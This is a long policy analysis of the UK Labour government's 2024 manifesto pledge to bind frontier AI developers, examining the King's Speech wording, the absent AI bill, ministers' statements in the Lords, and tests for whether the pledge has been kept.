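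Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. The EU addresses this by letting officials designate a smaller model once they know what it can do. Labour's capability threshold would have had the same advantage and would, in principle, have covered a model like R1, although the government might have discovered that R1 met the threshold only after its release.

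All three of Labour's descriptions cover a model used only inside the company that developed it, because they apply to developing a model, whether or not it is sold. The EU's coverage of such models is weaker. IAPP notes that the AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

In the US, by contrast, New York and California require large developers to send the regulator summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule, according to Cooley. Illinois has adopted a similar duty, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

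### Should the law have covered more?

The Tony Blair Institute argued for a narrow law on practical grounds. It said the companies building ever more capable models could afford to comply. It argued that a wider scheme would be unworkable, because so many people build and use AI and the government had few resources for enforcement, and that it would hold back smaller developers. The institute therefore wanted "low-resource" development to be exempt at first.

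Another argument for regulating developers rests on their position in the supply chain. Thousands of products may depend on one model, and the company that trained it can fix a dangerous ability once for all of them. A hospital or bank that buys the model usually cannot see how it was built, and neither can its regulator.

In 2024 even the Tony Blair Institute thought existing models posed limited security risks. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, accepts that Labour's pledge relied heavily on hypothetical future capabilities, but argues that those capabilities now exist. AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on two OpenAI models supports that argument.

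The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, wanted regulation to cover more than the most powerful models. On the day of the King's Speech, its director, Gaia Marcus, welcomed the plan to regulate those models but called it "only the first step". She wanted comprehensive legislation that also covered sensitive uses, such as live facial recognition by the police and AI in the workplace and the public sector. She said people would also need ways to find out how AI had affected them and to seek redress.

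A frontier law would do little about this. Facial recognition software, for example, is narrow and needs far less compute than a large language model, so no threshold in the table would cover it, but it can still lead the police to stop the wrong person. A general-purpose model that passes every test for biological and cyber dangers can also treat job applicants unfairly if an employer uses it to sort their applications. The developer may not know about this use.

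Existing regulators, which Labour would usually say deal with uses of AI, have patchy coverage. The Tony Blair Institute noted that educational technology had no regulator of its own. In October 2025 a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that education regulators had no explicit remit over technology in schools and that regulators generally lacked the resources to deal with AI. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes, who has introduced his own AI bill, rejects a "partial" approach. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), he asks for one law based on common principles for every sector.

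These are good reasons for more legislation, but they do not show that a narrow frontier bill would have been a mistake. Rules on facial recognition would do nothing about a model that can help someone grow a pathogen. A single bill covering both would have involved police powers, employment law and schools, each with its own department and lobby groups, and would probably have taken much longer to prepare. The more serious risk is that ministers would pass the narrow bill and treat the subject as finished. The Tony Blair Institute was worried about this, so it objected to the name "AI bill", which suggested something much broader, and proposed "frontier-AI safety bill" instead.

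## The manifesto pledge of June 2024

Labour published its election manifesto, *Change*, on 13 June 2024, three weeks before polling day and the day after Peter Kyle's speech at London Tech Week. Its policy on frontier AI takes up part of one sentence on page 35. Labour promised to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models" in two ways. It would introduce "binding regulation" for the "handful of companies" behind the most powerful models, and it would ban people from creating sexually explicit deepfakes.

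### Reading the sentence

Labour's aim is much broader than its measures. "Safe development and use of AI models" covers every model and everyone who uses one, but the regulation would apply only to a few developers, and the only measure aimed at users was the deepfake ban. Neither measure would apply if a letting agent used a chatbot that unfairly rejected tenants, though this would fall within the aim. Labour also promised to "ensure" safety, which no law could guarantee.

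The word "binding" meant that companies would have to comply, so renewing or extending the Bletchley agreement would not be enough. "Regulation" was a broad term that could cover either Lucy Powell's licence or a duty to send the government a short safety report once a year. Ministers can also make binding rules without a new Act if an existing one gives them the power. Kyle had spoken of legislation the day before, which makes a new Act the natural reading, but the manifesto did not promise one.

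Labour proposed to regulate companies according to how powerful their models were. A news agency report that afternoon, LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024), described the targets as the "biggest" AI firms, which is slightly different. Labour's description would include a small company with an exceptionally powerful model but exclude a huge one that only used other people's models.

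A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. Banning the creation of sexual deepfakes means making it a criminal offence, which would apply mainly to individuals and has little to do with testing frontier models. The Online Safety Act 2023 had already made it a crime to share such images without consent, but not to create them. The Conservative government had announced a creation offence in April 2024, but its bill fell when Parliament closed for the election. Labour was taking up a measure that ministers had already worked on, alongside another that had no published draft.

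In *Chips with everything*, a critical essay written a week after the election, Beetham reports that the campaign group End Violence Against Women objected that deterring people would take thousands of individual prosecutions. Beetham also notes that Labour suggested no penalties for the companies that supply the tools. The sentence thus contains two promises that need different laws, so a government could keep one without the other.

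### Where the pledge appears

The pledge is in the chapter on economic growth, under the heading "Driving innovation". Just before it, Labour promised an industrial strategy to support the AI sector, fewer planning barriers to data centres, a National Data Library and ten-year budgets for research institutions. Kyle had made the same case for data centres the day before, calling government "the most significant barrier" to building them, Davies reported.

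The manifesto's national security pages discuss cyber attacks and misinformation campaigns, but not AI. Labour could have put the pledge there, given Kyle's earlier warnings about weapons and elections.

The pledge shares a paragraph with another new policy, the Regulatory Innovation Office. Labour described existing regulators as "ill-equipped" to deal with new technologies that cut across industries. The office would help them update their rules, approve products faster and coordinate with one another. In March 2024 Kyle had called it a "pro-innovation body" that would set targets for approval times and compare them with those of other countries, according to UKTN's *Labour to publish AI strategy and revamp tech regulation, says Peter Kyle*.

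This made it easy to assume that the office would regulate the frontier companies, but Labour did not say so, and an office for speeding up approvals would be an odd choice to oversee safety tests. Mishcon de Reya's guide to the parties' AI policies nevertheless presented it as the means of introducing the binding regulation. Osborne Clarke, in *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, wrote that it was unclear whether the office would even coordinate the existing regulators' work on AI.

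### What survived and what was missing

| Element | When Labour had stated it | In the pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding force | November 2023, February 2024, 12 June 2024 | Yes |
| Only a few companies | November 2023, February 2024 | Yes |
| Report before training | November 2023, February 2024 | No |
| Safety tests under independent oversight | November 2023, February 2024 | No |
| Information security | November 2023 | No |
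| Release of test results | February 2024, and 12 June 2024 as "safety data" | No |
| Statutory footing for AISI | 12 June 2024 | No |
| "Urgently" | November 2023 | No |

Labour kept the general commitment in its manifesto but left out every specific duty. It may have abandoned the details, or it may have lacked room for them in a document covering the whole of government.

Much of the manifesto leaves out detail in this way. Labour promised "Martyn's Law", a full bill on security at public venues, in a single sentence that did not say what venues would have to do. Kyle's speech is stronger evidence. Labour's executive, shadow cabinet and affiliated unions approved the manifesto on 7 June. Five days later, Kyle was still promising to make frontier companies release their safety data and to give AISI a statutory footing. He is unlikely to have told investors this if the party had just rejected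 both ideas.

The law firm Osborne Clarke also read the speech and the manifesto together. It described the plan to make companies release safety data as current Labour policy, and added that the manifesto "simply states" that there would be regulation.

But Labour gave details for other pledges. The same chapter promises an Industrial Strategy Council "on a statutory footing", which is what Kyle wanted for AISI, and divides £7.3 billion of investment among five industries. Labour also set timetables, promising to update planning policy "immediately" and hold a defence review within its first year. In November it had promised to regulate frontier AI "urgently", as LBC reported, so the omission of any date from the manifesto's AI pledge looks deliberate.

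Labour most likely left the safety data and AISI's new status out of the manifesto only for brevity, since Kyle had promised both the day before. But neither the manifesto nor the reports of his speech mention notice before training, independent oversight or information security, so Labour may have dropped these by then or may not have decided on them. Because the manifesto also omitted the word "urgently", ministers were free to wait.

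In *Just Words?*, a study of the manifesto's language, Farnsworth (2026) observes that people often treat manifestos as contracts with voters, but that parties also use them to set priorities and project an identity. The AI pledge is weak as a contract, since nobody could use its text to hold Labour to the release of test results. It worked better as a message to voters that Labour would regulate powerful AI, and to most businesses that the rules would not apply to them.

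### How the sentence came to be written

Labour has not published its drafts, so the best evidence of the pledge's origin is its wording. The pledge closely follows the promise Kyle made as the Bletchley summit closed, printed in the Morning Star, except that "small group" became "handful". Chris Bryant, then a shadow minister for digital policy, also used the phrase "binding regulation" in opposition, in a passage quoted by Beetham, and followed it with the same three duties Kyle had announced. The phrase and the duties therefore seem to have been a shared party line, from which the manifesto kept only the opening promise of binding regulation.

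The party's formal policy process is a less likely source. Labour's National Policy Forum, which brings together members, unions and politicians, agreed its programme in July 2023, and the party conference approved it that October. Kyle announced his frontier AI duties a few weeks later, so the programme could not have drawn on them. Decision Marketing's *‘Govt to prioritise AI laws’ as Peter Kyle takes top role* mentions a 2023 conference commitment to amend data protection and equality law "to guard against discriminatory algorithms". The pledge does not include this commitment, which would have helped people harmed by ordinary uses of AI.

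Kyle's visit to the United States in February 2024 may have influenced the later versions of the policy. Daly (2024) reported in *Labour's Peter Kyle set for AI talks with tech giants* that he planned to meet Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google, Apple, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic. Party officials said he would discuss how AI could improve public services, for example by speeding up cancer scans and personalising lesson plans. Manancourt and colleagues reported that he also met officials from the National Security Council and the National AI Advisory Committee in Washington.

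Beetham suggests that Kyle came home keen to reassure the companies, and wrongly calls the visit "think-tank-funded". The parliamentary register of interests, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests*, shows that Lord Sainsbury, a former Labour science minister, paid £10,906.62 for travel and accommodation. Hakluyt, a corporate advisory firm, provided £2,758.95 worth of driver services in San Francisco. None of the companies Kyle planned to meet is listed as a donor for the trip.

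It is hard to judge whether the companies Kyle met on his visit influenced his position. The visit ran from 2 to 14 February, and the BBC broadcast his promise of a statutory code on 4 February, before he had held most of his meetings. The companies therefore cannot have talked him into that promise on the trip. The visit may have led to his softer language in June, but so may the four months of campaigning for business support that followed it. There is no public record of what the companies asked him to change.

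Outside organisations also helped Kyle with policy. The consultancy Public Digital lent him a member of staff four days a week from January to July 2024, in two arrangements worth £33,280 each. Faculty AI, a British company that builds AI systems for businesses and government, supplied someone one day a week from 1 May to 28 June for technical advice and research on AI policy, which it valued at £36,000. Labour was finishing its manifesto during this period.

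Faculty also did safety testing for AISI, according to Beetham, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. But it was unlikely to oppose detailed duties, because more compulsory testing might have brought it more work. The register records who paid for the help, but not what advice Kyle received or whether he took it.

Think tanks had been advising Labour for longer. Sifted's *The brains behind UK Labour's tech policy* (2023) lists Jeegar Kakkad of the Tony Blair Institute, who was working part-time with Labour on technology, and Kirsty Innes, who had just left that institute for Labour Together, a think tank close to the party leadership. According to Labour Together's *Who we are*, it hired Innes to help develop technology policy "for the next Labour Government". The Tony Blair Institute also paid £1,694 for Kyle to attend a programme on science and technology policy in Brussels in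 October 2023, a week before he announced the frontier AI duties.

Innes's public comments suggest that frontier AI was not her focus. She told the New Statesman in November 2023 that Labour wanted to improve people's lives now, and was less concerned with "what might happen in 50 years' time". She called for flexible regulators and noted that the Online Safety Act had taken six years. A Labour Together survey had found that the public worried most about misinformation, job losses and monitoring at work. Advice like this could explain why the pledge is short and sits in a chapter on growth, but the binding rules more likely came from Kyle's team.

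### The AI strategy that Labour promised

Labour might have set out the details in a separate AI strategy. In March 2024 Kyle told an event run by the trade association techUK that the party was working on one, and UKTN understood that it could be published "in the coming weeks". Labour had still not published it on 14 May, when Kyle told business leaders at a Science Museum dinner that it would launch in "a couple of weeks' time", according to City AM's *Labour to launch AI strategy within a ‘couple of weeks’*. Lord Holmes had recently told City AM that he saw "more positive signs" from Labour about legislation.

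Eight days after the dinner, Rishi Sunak called the general election. Labour does not appear to have published the strategy during the campaign or afterwards, and it never gave a reason. The election is an obvious explanation, since a party preparing a manifesto has reasons not to release a second document that might contradict it.

In July 2024 Kyle, now technology secretary, commissioned Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government published it on 13 January 2025, as Kyle announced in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The News' *UK reshapes its AI strategy under pressure to cut costs* described Clifford's task as devising "a new strategy". An outside adviser wrote this plan for the government, so it was not the party strategy Kyle had promised before the election. If Labour had finished its own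 strategy, ministers chose not to present it as their starting point.

The missing strategy might have contained little about frontier AI. Kyle told the techUK audience that it would cover the "deployment and the uptake" of AI in the public and private sectors, and that people would need to trust the technology before they adopted it widely. He also said, in Computer Weekly's *Labour will use AI to grow the economy by 0.5%*, that faster productivity growth from AI could give the government £72 billion more room in its budget within five years. Safety rules would have fitted under public trust, but there is no sign that Labour planned to publish the full set of duties in the strategy.

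### The other parties' manifestos

The Conservative manifesto promised to invest £1.5 billion in computing power, BusinessCloud reported. It also said that British leadership in AI would "accelerate human progress in the 21st century", as quoted in Decision Marketing's *Labour vows to put tech and AI at the heart of economy*. It did not promise binding rules for developers, although the Conservative government had already suggested them, as Slaughter and May's *What do the Pope, the Republic of Korea and the Labour manifesto* pointed out. Pinsent Masons therefore told its clients to expect a different approach if Labour won.

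The Liberal Democrats wanted a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors, with more transparency in the public sector. They also wanted Britain to help set international rules. The Green Party called for a precautionary approach in line with Europe's. Both proposals were broader than Labour's and would have done more about how organisations use AI. Neither party singled out the companies building the most powerful models, so Labour's half-sentence was the most specific promise of the four on frontier developers.

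### What a manifesto promise binds

A manifesto promise has some force in the House of Lords, whose members are not elected. In 1945 the new Labour government had a large majority in the Commons but very few supporters in the Lords. Viscount Cranborne, the Conservative leader there and later Marquess of Salisbury, accepted that peers should not block measures that voters had clearly approved at an election. This became the Salisbury convention. A joint committee of both Houses described the modern version in 2006:

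- The Lords give a manifesto bill a second reading, the vote on its general principle.
- They do not pass "wrecking amendments" that defeat what the government promised.
- They return the bill to the Commons in reasonable time.

The convention would have been useful to Labour, which had far fewer peers than the Conservatives in July 2024. If ministers introduced a bill requiring frontier companies to disclose their test results, peers could propose a different threshold or stronger confidentiality rules. An amendment making compliance voluntary would be a wrecking amendment, because the manifesto promised "binding" regulation. If the bill also restricted how employers use AI to choose staff, peers could argue that voters had never approved that part.

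The vague wording helps ministers, since almost any compulsory rule for frontier developers would match the pledge. It is less useful to anyone who wants a particular duty, because a peer who proposed an amendment requiring developers to give notice before training, for example, could not claim that the manifesto required it. The convention also applies only once there is a bill, and does not oblige the government to introduce one.

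The courts will not enforce manifesto pledges. In *R (Wheeler) v Office of the Prime Minister* (2008), the businessman Stuart Wheeler tried to hold Labour to its 2005 manifesto promise of a referendum on the proposed European constitution, which governments later replaced with the Lisbon Treaty. Wheeler argued that the two treaties were essentially the same and that he had a legitimate expectation of a vote because the government had led people to rely on its promise. The High Court rejected the claim. It found that the promise concerned a different treaty, and that whether a government should keep such a promise was in any case a political question. Ordering ministers to introduce a referendum bill would also have interfered with Parliament.

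A claim over the AI pledge would be even weaker than Wheeler's, which concerned a specific event, a referendum. The AI pledge has no date and does not mention a bill, and Labour made it in opposition. In *R v Secretary of State for Education, ex parte Begbie* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that promises Labour politicians had made about school funding before the 1997 election did not bind the later government. One reason was that an opposition party cannot know all the consequences of a promise until it takes office.

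Even a short pledge is useful for putting political pressure on the government. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article for Labour supporters, quoted the pledge and complained that ministers had still not introduced a bill, which it blamed on "competing priorities". The pledge can also be used to press Keir Starmer's successor. Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026, and Andy Burnham was likely to replace him, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). Ritchie urged a Burnham government to deliver the 2024 promise.

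## The King's Speech line and the missing bill

Keir Starmer became prime minister on 5 July 2024, and the King opened Parliament twelve days later. Shortly before the opening, the Financial Times reported that Starmer planned to introduce an AI bill in the King's Speech. *Starmer plans to introduce AI bill in King's Speech*, a blog post by Muffett, reproduced part of the article, including its references to the manifesto pledge and the "statutory code" that Peter Kyle had promised in February.

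On 16 July, UKTN's *AI bill expected in Starmer’s first King’s Speech in shift from Sunak* added details from the newspaper's account. The bill would focus on the production of large language models and improve the legal safeguards around advanced AI. It would be one of 35 bills in the speech. The Cabinet Office declined to comment.

The technology industry expected "a narrow AI Bill" on frontier models, according to techUK's *The first King's Speech of the new Government*. Davies (2024) wrote in *King's Speech* that many people had predicted a law similar to the EU AI Act, which covers far more than a few developers. The industry's version fits Labour's earlier statements much better. Davies also wrote, incorrectly, that the Conservatives had previously announced an AI bill.

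On Wednesday 17 July the King read out one sentence on frontier AI, saying that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on" those developing the most powerful models. TechCrunch reported that spokespeople for Downing Street and the technology department confirmed they had no plan for an AI bill yet and declined to add detail about the rules. The department also told CNBC that it would "consult on the details" before drawing up legislation, according to *Britain's Labour faces an uphill battle*, published by NBC Chicago that week.

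Nover wrote the following week in *From Sunak to Starmer* that the government had pulled the bill at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. The public evidence shows only that a newspaper expected a bill and none appeared. Ministers may have removed it late, or the newspaper's sources may have described a plan that ministers had never settled. The newspaper's forecast was also inexact about the number of bills, since the government announced 40, not 35.

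### What the sentence promised

The UK Government's published text of the speech gives the names of bills in square brackets after the promises they would carry out. The brackets name 29 of the 40 bills. The AI sentence has no brackets after it, and the background briefing notes list no bill on AI.

A missing bracket does not by itself make a promise weak. Several other promises also lack one, but ministers worded them more firmly.

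| Promise | Wording in the speech | Bill in brackets? |
|---|---|---|
| Great British Energy | "A Bill will be introduced" | Yes |
| Employment rights | The government "will legislate" | Yes |
| Leasehold reform | "Draft legislation will be published" | Yes, as a draft |
| Energy independence | "Legislation will be brought forward" | No |
| Junk food advertising to children | Ministers "will also legislate" | No |
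| The most powerful AI models | The government "will seek to establish the appropriate legislation" | No |

The most useful comparison is with junk food advertising, which ministers also promised to legislate on without naming a bill. They could do that through regulations, because the Health and Care Act 2022 already provided for the restrictions. No existing Act had set up a similar scheme for the developers of AI models, so the government would almost certainly need a new bill to impose the duties Kyle had described. Yet its promise on AI was weaker than its promise on junk food.

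The word "seek" appears eight times in the speech, but ministers said they would "seek" to produce legislation only in the AI sentence. The government would also seek a partnership with business, higher standards in schools, shorter hospital waiting times and better relations with Europe, none of which a government can guarantee. By contrast, ministers can introduce a bill whenever they choose, and Labour had a large enough majority to expect the Commons to pass it. The sentence just before the AI one has the same subject, "My Government", and says that it "will legislate".

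"Establish" is also an unusual verb here, since governments normally introduce legislation or bring it forward. The word can mean either to set something up or to find out what it is. In the second sense, the government was promising only to work out what law would be appropriate. The department's plan to consult on the details fits that sense, although the sentence allows both.

The speech was firmer than the manifesto in that it mentioned legislation. In June, Labour had promised "binding regulation" without saying that it would pass a law. But the speech left out the other half of the manifesto sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. It also omitted the statutory footing for the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that Kyle had promised at London Tech Week.

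### How people misread it

The AI sentence is in the same paragraph as the promise on employment rights, with a bracket naming the Employment Rights Bill between them. A quick reader could easily take both sentences to be about work. The Independent's *Labour announces host of new tech rules* described the references to AI as focused on making sure AI did not conflict with workers' rights, though it later quoted the line correctly.

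The briefing notes rule out the Employment Rights Bill as the planned AI legislation. The bill's entry quotes only the first sentence of the paragraph, then lists measures on zero-hours contracts, sick pay, unfair dismissal and trade unions, none of which concerns AI. The Department for Business and Trade was in charge of the bill, while Kyle's department was responsible for frontier AI.

Others thought the government had promised more than it had. Tech Monitor reported that ministers had announced a bill. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) wrote that "appropriate legislation" would be introduced to regulate the use of AI. Ministers had said only that they would seek to establish such legislation, and it was to cover people who develop models, not people who use them. UKTN's *King's Speech* (2024) more accurately explained that the line was not an explicit commitment to a bill.

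Because of these mistakes, a bank using a chatbot might have started preparing for rules that Labour had never proposed, and a frontier developer might have expected a bill within months.

### The technology bills that the government did list

The notes listed two bills for the technology department. The Digital Information and Smart Data Bill would support digital identity services and a map of underground pipes and cables, and would change parts of data protection law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing rules to more digital services and require organisations to report more cyber attacks. Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* explained to clients that the department's plans for AI appeared separately, in the speech itself.

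Neither of the two bills is in the speech, so Nover was mistaken in writing that the King had read them out. They are among 11 bills that appear only in the notes, as are bills on arbitration and on female bishops in the House of Lords. Taylor Wessing (2024), another law firm, called it odd that the speech left out the department's two bills but included a line from the department that had no bill.

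An entry in the notes was much more useful to a company trying to plan ahead than a line in the speech. The UK Government's entry on cyber security explained what the bill would do, said it would apply across the country and gave a telephone number for the officials in charge. It also noted that the current rules cover five sectors and have twelve regulators. A hospital or a water company could begin to work out what might change, while OpenAI and Google had only one sentence in the speech to go on. An entry did not mean a bill would arrive quickly, however. The notes called for "swift action" on cyber security, but ministers did not introduce the bill until November 2025.

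One listed bill, the Department for Business and Trade's Product Safety and Metrology Bill, did mention AI. It would give ministers powers to update the rules on manufactured goods. According to the notes, these powers would help Britain keep pace with "technological advances, such as AI", and deal with hazards such as e-bike battery fires. The current rules cover goods such as toys, fireworks, cosmetics and machinery.

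A power of this kind might help regulate a toy that uses AI to talk to children, or a machine whose software changes after the customer buys it. Nothing in the entry suggests that it would require developers to report training runs or hand over test results. The bill would also let ministers choose whether to copy new EU product rules or depart from them, so any link with Europe's AI rules would depend on later decisions.

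In his introduction to the notes, Starmer also wrote that the government would "harness the power of artificial intelligence as we look to strengthen safety frameworks". TechCrunch presumed he meant the product safety bill. He could equally have meant the frontier AI line, and "look to" is no firmer than "seek to". Osborne Clarke's *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?* counted only two mentions of AI in the notes, one in Starmer's introduction and one in the reprinted speech. It missed the product safety entry, so there are at least three.

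### Relief and impatience

Some investors were pleased. Nathan Benaich, founder of the AI investment firm Air Street Capital, told Reuters that AI labs would be "collectively breathing a sigh of relief" that the government had not rushed to regulate frontier models. In Coulter's *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, he also said that Britain's cautious approach, with separate regulators for each sector, gave it a crucial advantage over the EU. Benaich was guessing at how the labs felt, and his firm had an interest in their success.

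Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, asked ministers to bring forward a bill "as soon as is practicable" and hoped to see one early in the Parliament. She argued that voluntary commitments were not good enough and that only "hard rules enshrined in law" would give companies a reason to comply and regulators the power to act. She also wanted a legal basis for AISI.

Marcus welcomed the speech as confirmation that the government would seek to legislate "in this Parliament", which can last up to five years, but the speech itself did not give that deadline. A listed bill would have suggested action within the session, and without one, supporters of the policy had no date to hold ministers to.

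Most of the executives who spoke to reporters gave measured responses. In NBC Chicago's report, Zahra Bahrololoumi, who ran Salesforce in Britain and Ireland, welcomed the promise of "appropriate legislation" but wanted it to be nuanced. Lewis Liu of the software firm Sirion warned against heavy-handed regulation of every use of AI. He pointed out that software for diagnosing patients needs different rules from ordinary office software. Eleanor Lightbody, chief executive of the legal AI company Luminance, told UKTN that one set of rules for everything would be rigid and soon out of date.

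Liu and Lightbody objected to a much broader law than Labour had proposed. Their comments show how little the speech explained the policy, even to people who followed it professionally.

Liu and Herman Narula, head of the technology company Improbable, asked the government not to restrict open-source models, a question Labour had not settled. Matthew Holman, a partner at the law firm Cripps, thought companies might privately tell AISI what they were working on, without revealing trade secrets or source code. That would be milder than Kyle's call in February for "all of the test data", though no minister had said that Holman's version was the plan.

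### What ministers told Parliament

Ministers said more about AI in the Lords than Lucy Powell had in her Commons statement of 18 July. Lord Vallance, the new science minister and a former government chief scientific adviser, opened a debate on the speech on 22 July. According to Hansard's *House of Lords* (2024), he said the government "will bring forward highly targeted legislation" to place binding regulations on the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

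Five days after the speech, Vallance returned to the manifesto's wording, replacing "will seek to" with "will". He also argued for the law on economic grounds, saying that ending the uncertainty about regulation would strengthen public trust, improve security and make businesses more confident.

In the Lords' *King’s Speech (4th Day) Debate*, Clement-Jones (2024), who spoke for the Liberal Democrats on technology, hoped that the government's failure to announce an AI bill was "a mere timing issue" and asked to hear its intentions later in the debate. He also complained that the product safety bill could bring AI products into line with the EU AI Act before Britain had decided on its own approach, which put "the cart well in front of the regulatory horse".

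Fairfax (2024), a Conservative peer, said in *Lord Fairfax of Cameron debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* that the line went further than the last government had been willing to go, "but it is still not an AI Bill". He feared that officials were still catching up with frontier models while companies raced to build more powerful ones. Holmes, also a Conservative peer, argued in *King’s Speech (4th Day)* for a law covering every sector, with help for artists whose work companies had used without consent and for people harmed by automated decisions. He also suggested turning the planned Regulatory Innovation Office into an AI authority.

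Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, closed the debate. He told Holmes that the government would pursue "highly targeted legislation to protect innovation", and told another peer that Britain would work closely with the EU but take a different path on AI. He did not answer Clement-Jones's question about timing or say whether there would be a bill that session.

On 30 July the Labour peer Lord Knight asked what plans the government had to regulate AI. Baroness Jones, a junior technology minister, gave the fullest answer of any minister that month (Hansard, 2024). She said that "as set out in the King's Speech" the government would legislate to place targeted requirements on a handful of companies. The law would also put AISI on a statutory footing, with a permanent remit. The government would consult the public on the details before introducing the bill.

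Her answer went well beyond the speech she cited. The phrase "handful of companies" came from the manifesto, and the promise about AISI came from Kyle's campaign speech. She too said "will" without "seek". Her answer and Vallance's restored much of what the King's Speech had left out, but neither minister mentioned test results, notice before training or independent oversight.

The questions that followed showed how hard it would be to keep the law narrow. When Holmes raised copyright, Jones said the government would discuss it when it consulted on the new legislation. When Clement-Jones asked about live facial recognition, she said privacy would come up as ministers prepared the law. Lord Evans was worried about officials using AI to make decisions, and she promised him a fuller debate once there was a draft. But she told the Conservative Viscount Camrose that the legislation would be "highly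 targeted" and concentrate on the safety risks of the most powerful models. A bill limited to those risks could do little about copyright or facial recognition. Jones may just have been polite to peers in her first weeks as a minister, but Holmes, Clement-Jones and Evans could each reasonably have expected the consultation to cover his subject.

Lord Hannett, a Labour peer, asked for a timetable. Jones replied about jobs and workers' rights but gave no date. On 17 October Vallance told the Lords that the government would consult "in due course", according to Hansard. Clement-Jones's hope that the problem was only timing looks weaker now than in 2024, because the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include a standalone AI bill either (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

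### Why there was no bill

Commentators have offered several explanations for the missing bill, but government statements directly support only one, that a consultation was planned. The department told CNBC about the consultation in the week of the speech, and Jones confirmed it to the Lords on 30 July. Davies also relayed a Financial Times report on 17 July that the department would launch a consultation, with no timetable.

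These statements show what the government planned to do next, but not that the consultation was why it left out the bill, because ministers listed other bills on which they still wanted advice. They invited unions and businesses to comment on how to carry out the employment reforms, and still promised to introduce the employment bill within 100 days. They planned to spend the summer working out the planning bill's environmental provisions with nature organisations. A draft AI bill would also have fitted easily among the four draft bills on the list.

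It is reasonable to infer that the bill was unfinished. If the department intended to consult before drawing up legislation, it cannot have had a finished bill in July, and Jones spoke on 30 July of a draft that peers had yet to see. Labour had left most of the details open in opposition and had been in office for less than a fortnight. Jennifer Belissent, an executive at the data company Snowflake, told UKTN on 17 July that "legislation is being drafted", but she gave no source, and the department's statement is better evidence. As an explanation for the missing bill, however, unfinished drafting has the same weakness as the consultation, because ministers listed the cyber security bill even though it took another 16 months to reach Parliament.

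Some people thought that ministers were protecting their message on economic growth. Nover quotes an unnamed technology leader who had told the Financial Times, "My suspicion is that they opted not to present this", and who believed the government did not want to upset its "growth narrative". Nothing suggests that the speaker had inside knowledge.

The idea is plausible, because ministers did put growth first in the speech. But they also included the Employment Rights Bill, which worried businesses far more. In the debate of 22 July the Conservative Lord Callanan named leaders of Currys, Marks & Spencer and the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' group, who had warned about its effects. Vallance also presented AI regulation as good for business confidence. The best answer to these objections is that Labour had promised the employment reforms to the trade unions and could hardly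 have left them out, whereas few voters would notice a missing AI bill.

Pressure from AI companies is the least supported explanation. Companies had a motive to delay the law, and Kyle had arranged to meet several of them in February. But Benaich's remark about a sigh of relief shows only that an investor liked the outcome, not that anyone had lobbied for it. The reports from that week do not mention a company asking ministers, in a meeting or letter, to drop the bill, and some executives said they welcomed legislation.

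Nick Reiners, an analyst at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, suggested to Nover that AI may simply have been a lower priority than data and cyber security, as departments may face a limit on how many bills they can bring forward in a session. Of the technology department's two bills, one revived parts of a Conservative data bill that fell at the election, and the other updated existing rules that the notes described as needing urgent change. Frontier AI, by contrast, would have needed a law written from scratch.

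It is unclear from the notes whether such a limit existed. The transport and housing departments had five bills each, so there was no general limit of two per department, but business managers may have allowed a smaller department fewer. A shortage of places in July would not explain a longer delay, because the government could still add bills later in the session.

TechCrunch also speculated that Britain might want to see how the EU AI Act worked before writing its own law. The EU had published the final text only the week before. No minister gave this as a reason that month, though Jones told peers on 30 July that Britain wanted to coordinate with the EU and the United States.

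The bill was most likely missing because ministers had not decided what it should contain and saw little harm in waiting. The department's own statements support the first reason, but the second is a judgement about ministers' priorities. None of the three ministers who spoke in the Lords that month explained why AI was left off a list of 40 bills, some of which were no closer to being ready than an AI bill.

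## What would count as keeping the pledge

The manifesto promised "binding regulation" without saying what it would require, so ministers could present almost any AI law as delivery. The wording still gives a usable test. A measure keeps the pledge if it meets all of these conditions:

- It creates a legal duty, so a company that ignores it breaks the law.
- The duty falls on companies that develop AI models.
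- It covers them because their models are among the most powerful.
- Its purpose is to make the development of AI safe.

Labour promised to "introduce" this regulation, so a minister might argue that presenting a bill to Parliament was enough. But companies would have no duty until the bill became an Act and ministers brought the relevant part into force.

Data protection law shows why the last two conditions are needed. It already imposed duties on OpenAI and Google when Labour wrote its manifesto, but it protects privacy and applies regardless of how powerful a model is. If it counted, existing law would already have fulfilled the pledge. A new law covering every AI developer should count, because it would also bind the developers of the most powerful models, though it would disappoint the smaller firms that Labour had reassured.

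The government defines safety broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). Under this definition, a duty to protect a model from theft would count as a safety measure, but a duty to pay musicians for training data would not.

An Act would pass this test even if it only required the largest developers to send the government a two-page safety statement every year, with a small fine for failing to do so. A stricter test would require the duties Labour proposed in opposition: notice before training, safety tests under independent oversight, information security, and disclosure of test results to the government. A law without these duties would not break the manifesto, which omitted them all, but it would fall short of what Peter Kyle had said Labour intended.

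### The short bill planned for 2024

Kyle promised in November 2024 to make the voluntary agreements legally binding, and the Financial Times reported that he also planned to turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that Labour had meant to publish a short bill within months of taking office, and that the bill would have required companies to hand over large AI models for AISI to test.

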